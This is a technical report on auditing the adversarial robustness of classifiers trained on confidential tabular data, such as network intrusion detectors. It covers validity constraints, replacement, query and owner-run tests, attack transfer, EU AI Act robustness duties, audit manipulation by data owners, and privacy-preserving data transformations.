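# Auditing the Robustness of Classifiers Trained on Confidential Tabular Data

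## What an auditor needs and why the data cannot be shared

A robustness audit measures how easily small changes to a classifier's inputs lead to wrong answers. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. Here the data is tabular, so each input is one row of a table, such as a loan application or a summary of network traffic, and the output is a label such as "repay" or "default". An outside auditor normally wants rows like those in the classifier's training data, but banks, hospitals and network operators often cannot share them. One option is to give the auditor an altered version of the table that keeps its statistical structure but hides the individual records.

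Suppose a network operator runs an intrusion detector that reads a summary of each machine's traffic every minute and labels it benign or attack. The operator trained the detector on months of its own traffic logs. A large customer now wants an outside body to check whether an intruder could get past the detector by behaving slightly differently. The auditor asks for the logs, but the operator reasonably refuses because they record who communicated with whom, how the network is structured and which attacks the operator has already seen. In this report, the operator is the **data owner**, its logs are the **original table**, the running detector is the **deployed model**, and any altered data the operator does hand over is the **transformed release**.

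Vitorino, Maia and colleagues (2025) address the same problem in *SPATA*. They argue that finding a model's weaknesses typically requires access to at least part of the training and test data, which owners of sensitive or proprietary data cannot share. Their method converts the values in the table to strings of bin numbers. They tested it on two public intrusion-detection datasets because intrusion detection depends on monitoring private network activity.

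### A detector with two features

Suppose the detector uses only two features, or columns: the number of connections a machine opened in one minute and the number of those that the other side refused. It reports an attack when twice the opened count plus the refused count exceeds 60. On a chart with one count on each axis, the line where that sum equals 60 is the decision boundary, where the prediction changes.

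| Record | Opened | Refused | True label | Sum | Verdict | Best valid change | Verdict after change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 1 | benign | 25 | benign | none tried | benign |
| B | 24 | 3 | benign | 51 | benign | none tried | benign |
| C | 28 | 9 | attack | 65 | attack | 25 opened, 9 refused (sum 59) | benign |
| D | 60 | 50 | attack | 170 | attack | 57 opened, 50 refused (sum 164) | attack |
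| E | 20 | 15 | attack | 55 | benign | none needed | benign |
| F | 22 | 22 | attack | 66 | attack | 21 opened, 20 refused (sum 62) | attack |

The detector classifies five of the six records correctly, so its clean score, the score on unaltered inputs, is 83%. Now suppose an intruder can alter the attack records by at most three units in total across both columns. This limit is the perturbation budget, the largest change that the audit counts as a fair test. If the intruder behind record C opens three fewer connections per minute, the record falls below the boundary. The altered record is an adversarial example, a slightly changed input that makes the classifier give a wrong answer. The attacked score, the score on inputs after such changes, is four out of six, or 67%.

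Record F shows why the auditor must know the table's rules. Cutting the opened count from 22 to 19 is within budget and would lower the sum to 60, changing the verdict to benign. But a machine cannot have 22 refusals from 19 connections. "Refused is never more than opened" is a validity constraint, a rule that every real record satisfies, and no change that follows it moves F across the boundary. An auditor unaware of the rule would report an attacked score of 50%.

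Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, give the general definition for tables. Let $x$ be a record with true label $y$, and let $h$ be a classifier that assigns each class a score. A change $\delta$ produces an adversarial example when

$$\arg\max_c h_c(x+\delta)\neq y,\qquad \|\delta\|_p\le r,\qquad x+\delta\in\mathcal{X}_\Omega .$$

Here $r$ is the budget, $\mathcal{X}_\Omega$ is the set of rows that satisfy all the validity constraints, and $p$ determines how to measure the size of a change. The toy example adds up the absolute changes ($p=1$); Simonetto and colleagues used straight-line distance ($p=2$). The definition assumes that $y$ is still the correct label for the altered record. A person can check this for a photograph by looking at it, but not for a row of numbers, so the budget has to be small enough to make the assumption believable.

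An auditor cannot infer a classifier's accuracy under attack from its accuracy on clean data. Simonetto and colleagues attacked two neural networks that had clean accuracies of 95.3% and 95.1% on records of botnet traffic. Under their strongest attack, the first stayed at 95.3% and the second fell to 40.8%. Two faster attacks had not reduced either network's accuracy, and only a slow evolutionary search found the failures. Accuracy under a given attack is therefore an upper bound on a model's robustness, because a stronger attack may reduce it further.

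### What the auditor uses the data for

An attack needs a starting record. When Simonetto and colleagues gave the attacker full access, they started every attack from a genuine record in the test set to find out how far real records are from being misclassified. An attack that starts from a record unlike any real traffic may succeed easily without showing how robust the detector is on the traffic it handles.

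The auditor also needs to know each feature's scale, at least its range or spread, because a budget is meaningful only relative to how much the feature ordinarily varies. A change of three is large for refused connections but trivial for bytes transferred, since a single web page can run to millions of bytes.

Permitted combinations are harder to obtain. Simonetto and colleagues use rules that specify which features an attacker can change, each feature's bounds and type (whole number, category or continuous quantity), and the relations between features. In their loan data, open accounts can never outnumber total accounts. Their botnet data have 360 linear constraints. Someone who knows networking could write some of these down without help, but others come from the owner's own processing, because production systems often compute extra features by methods the owner keeps secret. A row that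 breaks one of those rules may be quarantined before the classifier acts on it, and an auditor who counts it as a successful attack has overstated the danger.

Finally, the auditor needs true labels. Without them, the auditor can see that a verdict changed but not whether the original verdict was right. The detector classifies record E as benign before and after any attack, and the auditor needs the label to know that this is a miss.

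Random numbers would be a poor substitute for real rows. Suppose the auditor tests the toy detector by drawing both counts at random between 0 and 100. About half the draws have more refusals than connections, which is impossible. The detector flags about 94% of the rest as attacks because the benign region is small, although nearly all the traffic on a working network would fall in that region. At best, roughly one draw in 150 is a possible row that the detector flags and that lies close enough to the boundary for a change of three to matter. None of the draws has a true label.

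More features make the problem worse. If each validity constraint passed half of all random rows, independently of the others, the ten relation rules in the loan data would pass about one row in 1,000, and the 14 rules in a phishing dataset from the same study would pass about one in 16,000. These figures are rough because real rules overlap, but an equality rule, such as a total that must match the sum of its parts, passes almost no random rows. Random inputs are still good for finding values that crash the program, but they are a poor way to learn how the classifier behaves on inputs close to real ones.

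### Why the owner refuses

The owner may be protecting people, business secrets or the security of the system, and a measure that protects one can leave the others exposed. In *Preserving data privacy in machine learning systems*, El Mestari, Lenzini and Demirci (2024) take the data owner's point of view and also treat privacy and confidentiality as separate concerns. They warn that off-the-shelf privacy technology does not ensure good protection.

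Most discussions start with personal data. Traffic logs contain addresses that can be traced to customers and employees, and nobody who receives the release should be able to learn much about any one of them. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) note in *Access Denied*, a study of what data auditors need, that experts consider deleting names and addresses insufficient to protect sensitive data. Whether an altered table still counts as personal data in law is a separate question. The law can also restrict who sees the data. The 2026 amendment to the EU AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence, allows providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive categories of personal data in order to detect and correct bias. Under the text on EUR-Lex, one condition is that no other party gets access to those data. This exception covers bias, not robustness, but it suggests how little room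 there is to simply send the table to an auditor.

A trade secret does not have to involve any individual. The operator's traffic volumes by customer type, or the formula for a computed feature that makes the detector work well, have commercial value as aggregates, so blurring individual records does not protect them. The owner has to withhold or disguise the facts themselves, by dropping a column or removing names and units, or bind the auditor by contract.

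Audits are awkward to arrange when data are confidential for security reasons. According to *Recital 76* of the AI Act's preamble, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, cyberattacks on AI systems can exploit assets such as training data. An intruder who knows what traffic an intrusion detector treats as ordinary knows what to imitate. A release that reproduces the detector's weak spots accurately enough for an audit would also reveal them to an intruder, so making the data more useful to the auditor makes a leak more dangerous. The sensible protection is to control who receives the release and where they may work on it.

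### Differential privacy

For personal data there is a protection with an exact definition. Differential privacy is a property of the procedure that produces a release, and it limits how much one person's record can change the probability of any output. Let $M$ be a procedure with some randomness in it, $D$ a table, and $D'$ the same table with one person's record added or removed. $M$ satisfies $\varepsilon$-differential privacy when, for every such pair of tables and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

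$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S].$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection. At $\varepsilon=1$ the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 2.72, so no output can be more than 2.72 times as likely with a given person's record in the table as without it. Someone who thought it 50% likely that a particular customer was in the logs could raise that estimate to at most 73% after studying the release.

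Differential privacy is usually achieved by adding noise. Zaccour and colleagues describe adding a random amount to summary figures, such as the counts of right and wrong predictions, which works well because one record barely changes the totals. But the definition treats everything about one person as a single record, and in traffic logs a customer may fill thousands of rows. If the procedure protects only single rows at $\varepsilon=1$, the guarantee for a customer with ten rows weakens to $\varepsilon=10$. That customer's data could then change the probability of a result by a factor of up to about 22,000, which leaves them with little protection.

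Protecting the data can also make audits less accurate. Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits of two predictors, one for repeat offending and one for healthcare coverage, and found that minimising and anonymising individual-level data could sharply increase the auditor's error. They measured fairness between groups, which they describe as one of the simplest audit tasks. Robustness tests depend on finer detail near the decision boundary, so their error may well increase more, but this is an inference from fairness audits.

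### How much of the model the auditor sees

Zaccour and colleagues adopt a scale of model access from earlier work by Casper and colleagues. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can inspect the whole model, including its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and train it further. Grey-box access lies between the two and reveals some of the model's inner workings. Outside-the-box access provides written material, namely the methodology, the documentation and the owner's internal evaluations.

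The level of access determines which attacks are possible in a robustness test. With full internals, the auditor can calculate which way to change each feature to push the model towards an error, at least for models such as neural networks. Partial internals may or may not be enough for this. With queries alone, the auditor has to search for such changes by trial and error. With only documentation, the auditor cannot attack the deployed model and has to train a replacement on whatever data the owner releases, hoping that the two models share the same weaknesses.

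An auditor of confidential data often deals with an owner who will allow queries to the model, or even inspection of it, but will not share the data. Simonetto and colleagues built ten scenarios that are a fair way to grade attackers, but none covers this case. The scenarios range from an attacker who has the model, its data and the validity constraints to one who has only a similar dataset from elsewhere. In every scenario where the attacker can inspect or query the model, the attacker also has the full training and test sets.

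### The robustness duty in the EU AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 15* gives the AI Act's requirement that high-risk systems reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently throughout their life. The article uses "robustness" differently from researchers. In paragraph 4, the term concerns errors, faults and inconsistencies, and the suggested remedies include backup systems. Paragraph 5 covers adversarial examples under cybersecurity and requires technical solutions to include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to them. An audit like the network operator's mainly concerns paragraph 5.

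Article 15 sets no pass mark and no perturbation budget. It requires providers to declare accuracy figures in the instructions for use but has no equivalent rule for scores under attack. The Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify shortcomings in these provisions and offer their analysis as a basis for the standards that should fill the gaps. Vitorino and colleagues write that, as such legislation arrives, organisations must start to allow external verification of their models, which Article 15 alone does not require.

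The duty does not apply yet either. The 2026 amendment to the Act (Regulation 2026/1744, or the Digital Omnibus on AI) took effect on 27 July. It kept the wording of Article 15 but postponed its start to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a practitioners' note from November, gives the same dates and adds that they do not depend on when the technical standards appear. A system in use before its date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

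Under the Omnibus, a high-risk system counts as compliant with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, and meets the conditions in Article 12(1) of that law. Those requirements cover adversarial examples, so some providers may be able to meet them without a separate assessment under Article 15.

The operator's intrusion detector probably falls outside the high-risk class. Under the Act's preamble, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify as safety components (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*). The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page accordingly excludes a system that monitors electricity-grid network traffic for intrusions from the high-risk class. The page refers to draft guidelines of 19 May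 2026, which are not strictly binding but will influence regulators (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *AI Act Update*). The operator's customer will therefore have to require the audit by contract. A bank that develops a new credit-scoring model and puts it into service after 2 December 2027 will have to comply with Article 15.

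## Deciding what the audit is to show

An operator and its customer can disagree about what an audit result means, because "the detector passed" could describe three different tests. The auditor may have attacked a model of its own, sent prepared inputs to the operator's detector, or asked the operator to run the attack in-house. Each test requires something different from the data owner and supports a different conclusion, so the operator and customer should choose one before any data is shared.

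### Three ways to run the test

In a **replacement test**, the auditor receives a transformed release with labels, trains a new classifier on it (the **replacement model**) and attacks that classifier, without using the deployed model. The result shows how easily an attacker can fool a model trained on data with this structure. If every replacement model is easy to fool, the owner has reason to worry about any detector built on these logs, but this is indirect evidence about the deployed one. Vitorino and colleagues tested SPATA this way. They attacked new intrusion detectors trained on the converted data, but did not try the resulting adversarial examples on the detectors trained on the original data.

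In a **query test**, the auditor uses the release to build test inputs, the owner converts them to original units, and the deployed model classifies them. A wrong classification is a real failure of that model if the converted input is a possible record, stays within the perturbation budget and keeps its true label. The conversion is the weak point. Suppose the release gives the opened count only in ranges of five, so that record C's 28 connections become "25 to 29". The change that makes the toy detector misclassify the record, from 28 to 25, stays inside that range, so the auditor cannot request it. If the auditor requests the next range down, "20 to 24", and the owner converts it to its midpoint, 22, the detector classifies the record as "benign". But the record has then moved by six connections, twice the budget, so the auditor cannot treat the result as a failure.

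In an **owner-run test**, the auditor writes the attack code, and the owner runs it on the original table against the deployed model and returns only the scores. This directly measures the attacked score on genuine records. However, the auditor sees neither the table nor the run, and the owner has to inspect the code first, because a program that reads the table could also copy rows into its output. The auditor can still use a transformed release to debug the code and learn each feature's scale.

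| Test | What the owner releases | Model under attack | Whom the parties must trust | Justified conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement test | Transformed table with labels | Replacement model | Auditor trusts the owner to have made the release fairly; owner trusts the auditor to protect it | Models trained on such data do, or do not, tend to have this weakness |
| Query test | Transformed table, plus answers to queries | Deployed model | As above; auditor also trusts the owner's conversion and answers | The deployed model fails on these particular inputs |
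| Owner-run test | Scores only, or scores plus a release for development | Deployed model | Auditor trusts the owner to run the agreed code on the agreed table and model; owner trusts the code | The deployed model has this attacked score, on these records, under this attack |

### Why a replacement can mislead

Suppose an auditor trains a replacement on the six records of the toy table. The deployed detector counts opened connections twice and sets its limit at 60, but the replacement learns to report an attack when the two counts add up to more than 30. This simpler rule classifies all six records correctly, one more than the deployed detector. No change of three units gets any attack record past it, so its attacked score is 100%, compared with 67% for the deployed detector. The auditor therefore misses both the evasion by record C and the deployed detector's error on record E.

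The opposite error can lead an operator to fix a weakness that its detector does not have. Another rule that fits all six records reports an attack when more than seven connections are refused. Under this rule, record C, with nine refusals, would no longer be reported if these were cut to six. With the same change, the deployed detector computes a sum of 62 and still reports an attack.

A matching clean score would not rule out such a mismatch. The two botnet networks showed this, and *TabularBench* (2024), a benchmark of more than 200 neural networks for tabular data, reports the same pattern across tasks.

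### How far attacks transfer

Adversarial examples built on one model often fool another, an effect researchers call transfer. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) gives the usual explanation, that models trained on similar data tend to divide the input space in similar ways. The study used examples built on a neural network to attack a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. A forest has no gradient, which an attacker would use to work out which way to push each feature.

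Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) give the most complete figures for tabular data in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*. They attacked nine models on each of three datasets, then tried each model's adversarial examples on the other eight models. The table below gives their results for XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. Each score is the percentage of records in the class of interest, such as phishing addresses, that XGBoost still classified correctly.

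| Dataset | No attack | Attacked directly | Attacked with examples from the other eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 67.9 | 10.3 | 10.2 to 58.5 |
| Phishing addresses | 97.4 | 16.3 | 46.6 to 77.9 |
| Intensive-care patients | 80.4 | 35.7 | 56.7 to 73.2 |

On the loan data, an auditor with the right replacement would have found almost exactly what a direct attack found, but on the phishing data, an auditor with even the best replacement would have missed much of the weakness. The auditor cannot tell which case applies without attacking the deployed model.

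Two neural networks on the loan data show how large the mismatch can be. RLN and STG had clean scores of 68.1% and 66.0%, but a direct attack reduced RLN to 0.0% and STG only to 52.6%. If the operator ran RLN and the auditor trained an STG as its replacement, the auditor would report an attacked score of 52.6% for a model whose actual score is 0.0%. Testing the RLN on the STG's adversarial examples would not have corrected this, as RLN still scored 58.0% on them. If the roles were reversed, the auditor would report a score of 0.0% for a model that withstands most attacks.

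Attacks transferred from another model are sometimes stronger than direct ones. A direct attack reduced the random forest's accuracy on the loan data to 27.5%, while examples built on a neural network called VIME reduced it to 6.5%. The direct attack was probably weaker because it had no gradient to follow and had to rely on search. Even an auditor with full access to a tree-based model should therefore also try examples built on a substitute neural network.

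Even with the same type of model, attacks transfer less well if the data differ. Djilani and colleagues tested this with two foundation models for tables, which come pre-trained and read labelled rows as part of their input. On the loan data, one of them, TabPFNv2, fell to 9.2% when the attacker's copy used exactly the same labelled rows, to 32.6% when the copy used a fresh sample from the same training set, and to 46.0% when the copy used only a tenth of the rows. (These figures are from the paper's table; its text describes the loan result differently.) All of these rows were genuine. A transformed release also changes the values, so transfer could be worse, but these experiments do not test that.

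For network traffic, the evidence on transferred attacks conflicts. Simonetto and colleagues found that none of their botnet detectors was vulnerable to them, even when the attacker had the full training set. These included the network that a direct attack had reduced to 40.8%. But *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) reports that attacks often transfer to large language models that classify traffic. Across eight pairings of model and dataset, examples built on XGBoost succeeded 50.1% of the time on average and those built on logistic regression 50.5%, though on one dataset the rates were only 29% to 40%. The two studies used different targets, data and attacks, so neither shows whether transferred examples would fool the operator's detector. If they do, the auditor has found a real weakness, but if they fail, the detector may still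 be as vulnerable to direct attack as that botnet network.

The auditor can improve the odds of transfer a little. In *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026), a study of malware detection, examples made in a single step on a neural network transferred to a random forest 18.9% of the time at a small budget, compared with 16.0% for examples refined over many steps. The refined examples fitted the neural network's own decision boundary too closely. Choosing a replacement for its robustness seems not to help. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), which studied image classifiers rather than tabular ones, found correlations between a replacement's robustness and how well its examples transfer that ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, too inconsistent to guide the choice.

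### What to fix in writing

Small decisions about the attack can change the verdict of whichever test the parties choose, so the parties should write them down before anyone sees a score.

The first thing to decide is what the attacker knows. In Simonetto and colleagues' transfer scenarios, attackers who did not know the validity constraints failed completely, even against models that were easily fooled by attackers who did. *TabularBench* also warns that ignoring the constraints makes models look more robust than they are, because the attack wastes effort on impossible rows. Record F in the toy table had the opposite effect, making the model look less robust than it was, so the specification should count invalid rows as failed attacks.

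The next decision is what the attacker can change. In the botnet data, Simonetto and colleagues treated 432 of the 756 features as changeable and did not let the attacker reduce the number of connections. The toy example allows such reductions, on the assumption that an intruder can slow down a scan and still complete it. Someone who knows the network has to decide whether to allow them.

The budget should be in original units because its size is hard to judge in scaled units. Djilani and colleagues used a budget of 0.5 and took their conventional models from *TabularBench*, whose sample code rescales every numerical feature to between 0 and 1. On that scale, a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker move one feature across half its range. For a connection count that ranges from 0 to 2,000 a minute, that would be a change of 1,000 connections a minute, which few people would consider small.

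Accuracy is a poor metric when attacks are rare. Only 0.74% of the records in the botnet data are botnet traffic, so a detector that never raised an alarm would be over 99% accurate. Vitorino and colleagues prefer macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class. A class's F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of records given that label that belong to the class) and recall (the share of records in the class that are given the label). For a customer worried about intruders, recall on attacks is easier to interpret, and macro F1 can be reported alongside it as a check on false alarms.

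The query limit alone can determine the result of an audit. Simonetto and colleagues ran the same search attack on one botnet detector with different limits. The detector's score was 96.4% with 2,500 calls to the model, 94.0% with 10,000, 30.3% with 20,000 and 1.0% with 40,000. An auditor who stopped at 10,000 would have passed it. The operator's detector gives one verdict per machine per minute, so an intruder probing it live from one machine would need about 28 days to collect 40,000 verdicts. That is slow but possible, and an intruder with several machines would be faster.

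Finally, most attacks are partly random, so one run is not enough. The botnet network fell to 40.8% on average over five runs, with a spread of 4.7 points either way.

For the toy intrusion detector, the completed specification could look like this. The sample size, pass threshold and dates are illustrative.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Test | Query test, followed by an owner-run test |
| Model | The detector version in service on 1 October |
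| Starting records | 400 attack records, which the auditor picks at random from all those logged in September |
| Attacker's knowledge | Knows both features and the validity constraint; has similar traffic from elsewhere; cannot see the model or the logs, but can see verdicts |
| Attacker's goal | Make the detector label an attack record benign |
| Changeable features | Opened and refused counts, in whole numbers, with refused never more than opened and neither below zero |
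| Perturbation budget | Three connections in total across both counts, per one-minute record |
| Metric | Share of attack records that the detector still flags; macro F1 reported alongside |
| Records missed before any attack | Count as failures |
| Pass threshold | At least 90% flagged after the attack |
| Query limit | 40,000 per starting record, with the score at 2,500 also reported |
| Repeated runs | Five; a record counts as evaded if any run succeeds |

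On the toy table's six records, the detector flags three of the four attacks before any change and two of the four afterwards, and 50% would clearly fail. With 400 records, a score near 90% has a standard error of about 1.5 points from sampling alone, so the parties should also agree what happens if the result is 89% or 91%.

### How an owner could tilt the result

The owner prepares the release, runs the model and often pays for the audit, so it has the opportunity and a motive to influence the outcome. The simplest way is to leave out records that would make the model look less robust. If the owner drops record C from the toy table, the detector classifies four of the remaining five correctly both before and after the attack, so the attack appears to do no harm. An owner could also make several releases with different settings, attack a replacement model trained on each, and hand over the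 release that gives the best result.

Most research on this kind of manipulation concerns fairness audits, which check whether a model treats groups of people equally. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report on a case outside machine learning audits. Meta monitored the searches that Japanese regulators ran in its public library of advertisements, then ran the same searches and deleted the scam advertisements it found, so the regulators saw fewer of them than ordinary users did.

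An owner who recognises the auditor's queries to a model can do the same by changing a few answers. Godinot and colleagues calculate that in a fairness audit with 400 queries, split evenly between two groups, changing two answers is enough to hide a gap of one percentage point. Similarly, in a robustness audit with 400 attack records, each answer counts for a quarter of a percentage point, so changing four answers raises the attacked score by one point.

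The auditor can plant check queries whose honest answers it already knows, for instance from the live service. If the owner changes $m$ of $n$ answers, and each of $k$ check queries has a probability $q$ of going unrecognised, the chance of catching the owner is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{qm}{n}\right)^{k}.$$

If the owner changes four of 400 answers and $q=0.8$, five check queries catch the owner about 4% of the time, and fifty do so about 33% of the time. Check queries alone are therefore a weak way to detect small amounts of cheating.

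The protocol proposed by Godinot and colleagues forces an owner who cheats to change more answers. Both sides agree on a large set of inputs, and the owner commits to the model's answers for all of them. The auditor then reads a random part of these answers, using a cryptographic technique that hides which ones it reads. In their calculations for a dataset on repeat offending, an owner hiding half of a racial disparity had to change 156 answers instead of 39, and with fifty check queries the chance of detection rose from 68% to 90%. On a hate-speech dataset where one group was very small, the chance rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%.

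This protocol would suit a query test in which the auditor prepares the full list of inputs from the release beforehand, but not a search attack, in which each query depends on the previous answer. Much of the list would have to be unaltered records. Otherwise, the owner could pick out the adversarial examples because they are near-copies of one another.

Other defences depend on what the auditor already knows. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), also about fairness, considers an owner who receives all the queries at once and can plan a full set of answers. It proposes that the auditor have an independent idea of what likely answers look like. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) examines an earlier line of work, which assumes that the owner's answers all fit a single model of a type the auditor knows. An owner who overrides individual answers by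 hand may break that assumption.

For the intrusion detector, the contract can provide most of the protection. The operator agrees to include every record from September, so it cannot drop record C. The auditor sets the transformation's settings and any random seed, and the operator makes one release and discloses any trial versions. Before the test, the operator gives the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the model file and the original table, which would expose a later swap. In the owner-run test, the operator also hands over the log of every run, including crashed and repeated runs.

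A fingerprint cannot prove that the file was the one in use. The auditor needs the live detector's outputs to show that. If the customer receives alerts about its own machines, it can send agreed traffic across the network during the audit, and the auditor can compare the resulting alerts with the tested model's outputs on the same traffic.

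## Choosing how to transform the data

The operator and its customer have agreed on a query test followed by an owner-run test, so the operator must now decide what to give the auditor. It can coarsen the logs, add noise to them, rotate or project them, generate synthetic records from them, or release only noisy totals.

For a robustness test, the release must preserve small distances, rare records such as attacks, and the links between columns, including the validity constraints. For a query test, the owner must also be able to convert the auditor's points back into records.

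### Coarsening

The simplest way to make values less exact is binning. With bins of width $w$, the owner replaces a value $x$ with the bin number

$$b(x)=\lfloor x/w\rfloor ,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. With $w=5$, for example, bin 5 covers values from 25 to 29. SPATA belongs to this family and uses bins within bins.

Binning keeps the overall shape of each column's distribution and the rough position of each record, but it blurs any distance smaller than a bin. If values are spread evenly within bins of five, cutting a connection count by three moves it into the next bin down three times out of five, where the change looks like a cut of five. Otherwise the change doesn't show. Binning can also break rules that link columns. If a row lists 4 refused connections, 4 accepted ones and a total of 8, the bin midpoints are 2, 2 and 7, which no longer add up.

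Under k-anonymity, the owner coarsens the columns that could identify someone until every combination of values in them occurs in at least $k$ rows. Suppose the operator sets $k=2$ and bins both toy counts by tens. Records B and C now share a combination (20 to 29 opened, 0 to 9 refused), but each of the other four records has a combination of its own. The operator has to widen the bins further or delete those four rows. Rare records are the most likely to be deleted, because few others resemble them. Records B and C are also of little use, because B is benign and C is an attack, and the release no longer shows any difference between them.

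The owner can also sort the records into small groups of similar ones and replace each record with its group's average:

$$x'_i=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{j\in G}x_j ,$$

where $G$ is the group that contains record $i$. Column averages stay exactly the same. So does any linear rule that all the records obey: if refusals never exceed connections in the records, they never do in an average of them. But averaging can hide mistakes near the decision boundary. Averaging E with F gives 21 opened and 18.5 refused connections, a sum of 60.5. The detector reports that as an attack, so its miss on record E disappears.

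The deployed model can classify a bin's midpoint or a group's average directly. But in a query test, the bins have to be narrower than the budget, so they hide very little.

### Adding noise to each value

Here the owner adds a separate random number with mean zero to every entry:

$$x'=x+\eta .$$

The noise cancels out over many rows, so column averages stay about right. It increases the columns' spread, but the auditor can subtract the increase if the owner discloses the noise level. The noise distorts individual rows more. For example, Record F has equal counts of opened and refused connections, so its noisy version breaks the validity constraint in half of all draws.

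Once the noise is about as large as the budget, it hides small distances from the detector's limit. Suppose the operator adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of three to each count. Record C's sum is 65, five above the limit, and the noise gives that sum a standard deviation of 6.7. In about 23% of draws, the detector would classify the noisy record C as benign even without an attack.

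Even that much noise gives almost no formal protection. The standard way to protect a count between 0 and 100 with differential privacy is to add noise from a Laplace distribution, with an average size of $100/\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon=1$, the average noise is as large as the column's range. To reduce the average to three, the operator has to raise $\varepsilon$ to about 33, which makes the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ over 200 trillion.

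Noisy rows are in the original units, so the deployed model can classify them once someone has rounded the values and repaired any that break the data's rules. But each repair changes the record again. In a replacement test, training on noisy values can also change how robust a model is.

### Rotations and random projections

To rotate a table, the owner first scales the columns to comparable ranges and then multiplies every record by a secret matrix $R$:

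$$x'=Rx,\qquad R^{\top}R=I .$$

The condition on $R$ preserves all straight-line distances, so $\|Rx-Ry\|_2=\|x-y\|_2$, and rare records stay as far from the others as before. In the toy table, a 45-degree rotation turns record C from (28, 9) into (13.4, 26.2), and its evading version from (25, 9) into (11.3, 24.0). The two are still three units apart, but the absolute changes in the two coordinates add up to 4.2 instead of 3, so the parties would have to define the budget as a straight-line distance.

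Rotation preserves small distances better than any other family of transformations. But every new column mixes all the old ones, so the auditor cannot tell what units the features had, which were whole numbers or which an intruder controls. A rule such as "refused is never more than opened" is still linear after rotation, but the auditor cannot write it down without the rotation matrix. The owner could supply the rotated rules, but each rule that the auditor recognises reveals part of the matrix. An auditor who could match enough rotated records to known originals could work out the whole matrix, and for two columns, two records would usually be enough.

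Rotation also affects replacement models. Decision trees split on one column at a time, so a forest trained on rotated columns draws different boundaries from one trained on the originals, even with identical settings.

The owner can undo a rotation exactly, since $x=R^{\top}x'$. In a query test, the auditor could therefore choose altered points in the rotated space. The owner could then convert them back and reject the impossible ones, but the auditor would have to trust those rejections.

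A random projection goes further and reduces $d$ columns to a smaller number $m$:

$$x'=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\,Gx ,$$

where $G$ is an $m\times d$ matrix of random normal numbers. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma says that such a projection can roughly preserve all distances if $m$ is large enough. For 10,000 records, a standard version of the lemma needs about 440 columns to keep squared distances within 50%, and about 7,900 to keep them within 10%. The botnet data that Simonetto and colleagues used have 756 features, so for a table like that, only the loose guarantee allows any reduction at all. Projections often do better than the guarantee, but nobody can reverse them. Many different records land on the same projected point, so the owner cannot tell which record an altered point stands for. That rules out a query test.

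### Synthetic records

To make a synthetic table, the owner fits a statistical model to the original table and draws new rows from it. Generators differ in how they model the links between columns. A Gaussian copula describes each column separately and ties the columns together with correlations. CTGAN trains two neural networks against each other, one producing rows and the other trying to tell them from real ones. PrivBayes approximates the whole table as a product of smaller parts,

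$$P(x_1,\dots,x_d)\approx\prod_{i}P(x_i\mid \text{a few other columns}),$$

and adds noise to each part before drawing rows, which makes the result differentially private.

In their survey *How to DP-fy Your Data*, Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025) call it a dangerous misconception that synthetic data is inherently private. Generators can memorise their training data and produce near-copies of real records, a risk that differential privacy limits. The survey reports that the dominant private methods for tables still select some statistics of the original data, measure them with noise, and estimate a distribution that fits the measurements.

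A synthetic table of this kind keeps the relationships that someone selected and loses most of the others. Suppose the operator's generator learns how each count relates to the label, but not how the two counts relate to each other. It might then produce a synthetic attack record with record C's 28 connections and record D's 50 refusals, which is more refusals than connections. Four of the 16 ways to combine the opened and refused counts of the four attack records are impossible.

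The parties can reduce this problem by choosing the statistics together. *A Framework for Auditable Synthetic Data Generation* (Houssiau, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) proposes that the analyst and the owner agree beforehand which statistics the synthetic data should keep. These can include the fact that certain rows never occur, so the operator could build in its validity constraints. To check that the generator uses nothing else, the owner builds two tables that agree on every permitted statistic and otherwise differ as much as possible. If the generator's outputs for the two tables differ by more than chance, it is using information beyond the permitted statistics. The analyst develops code on the synthetic data, and the owner then runs it on the real table, much as in the owner-run test.

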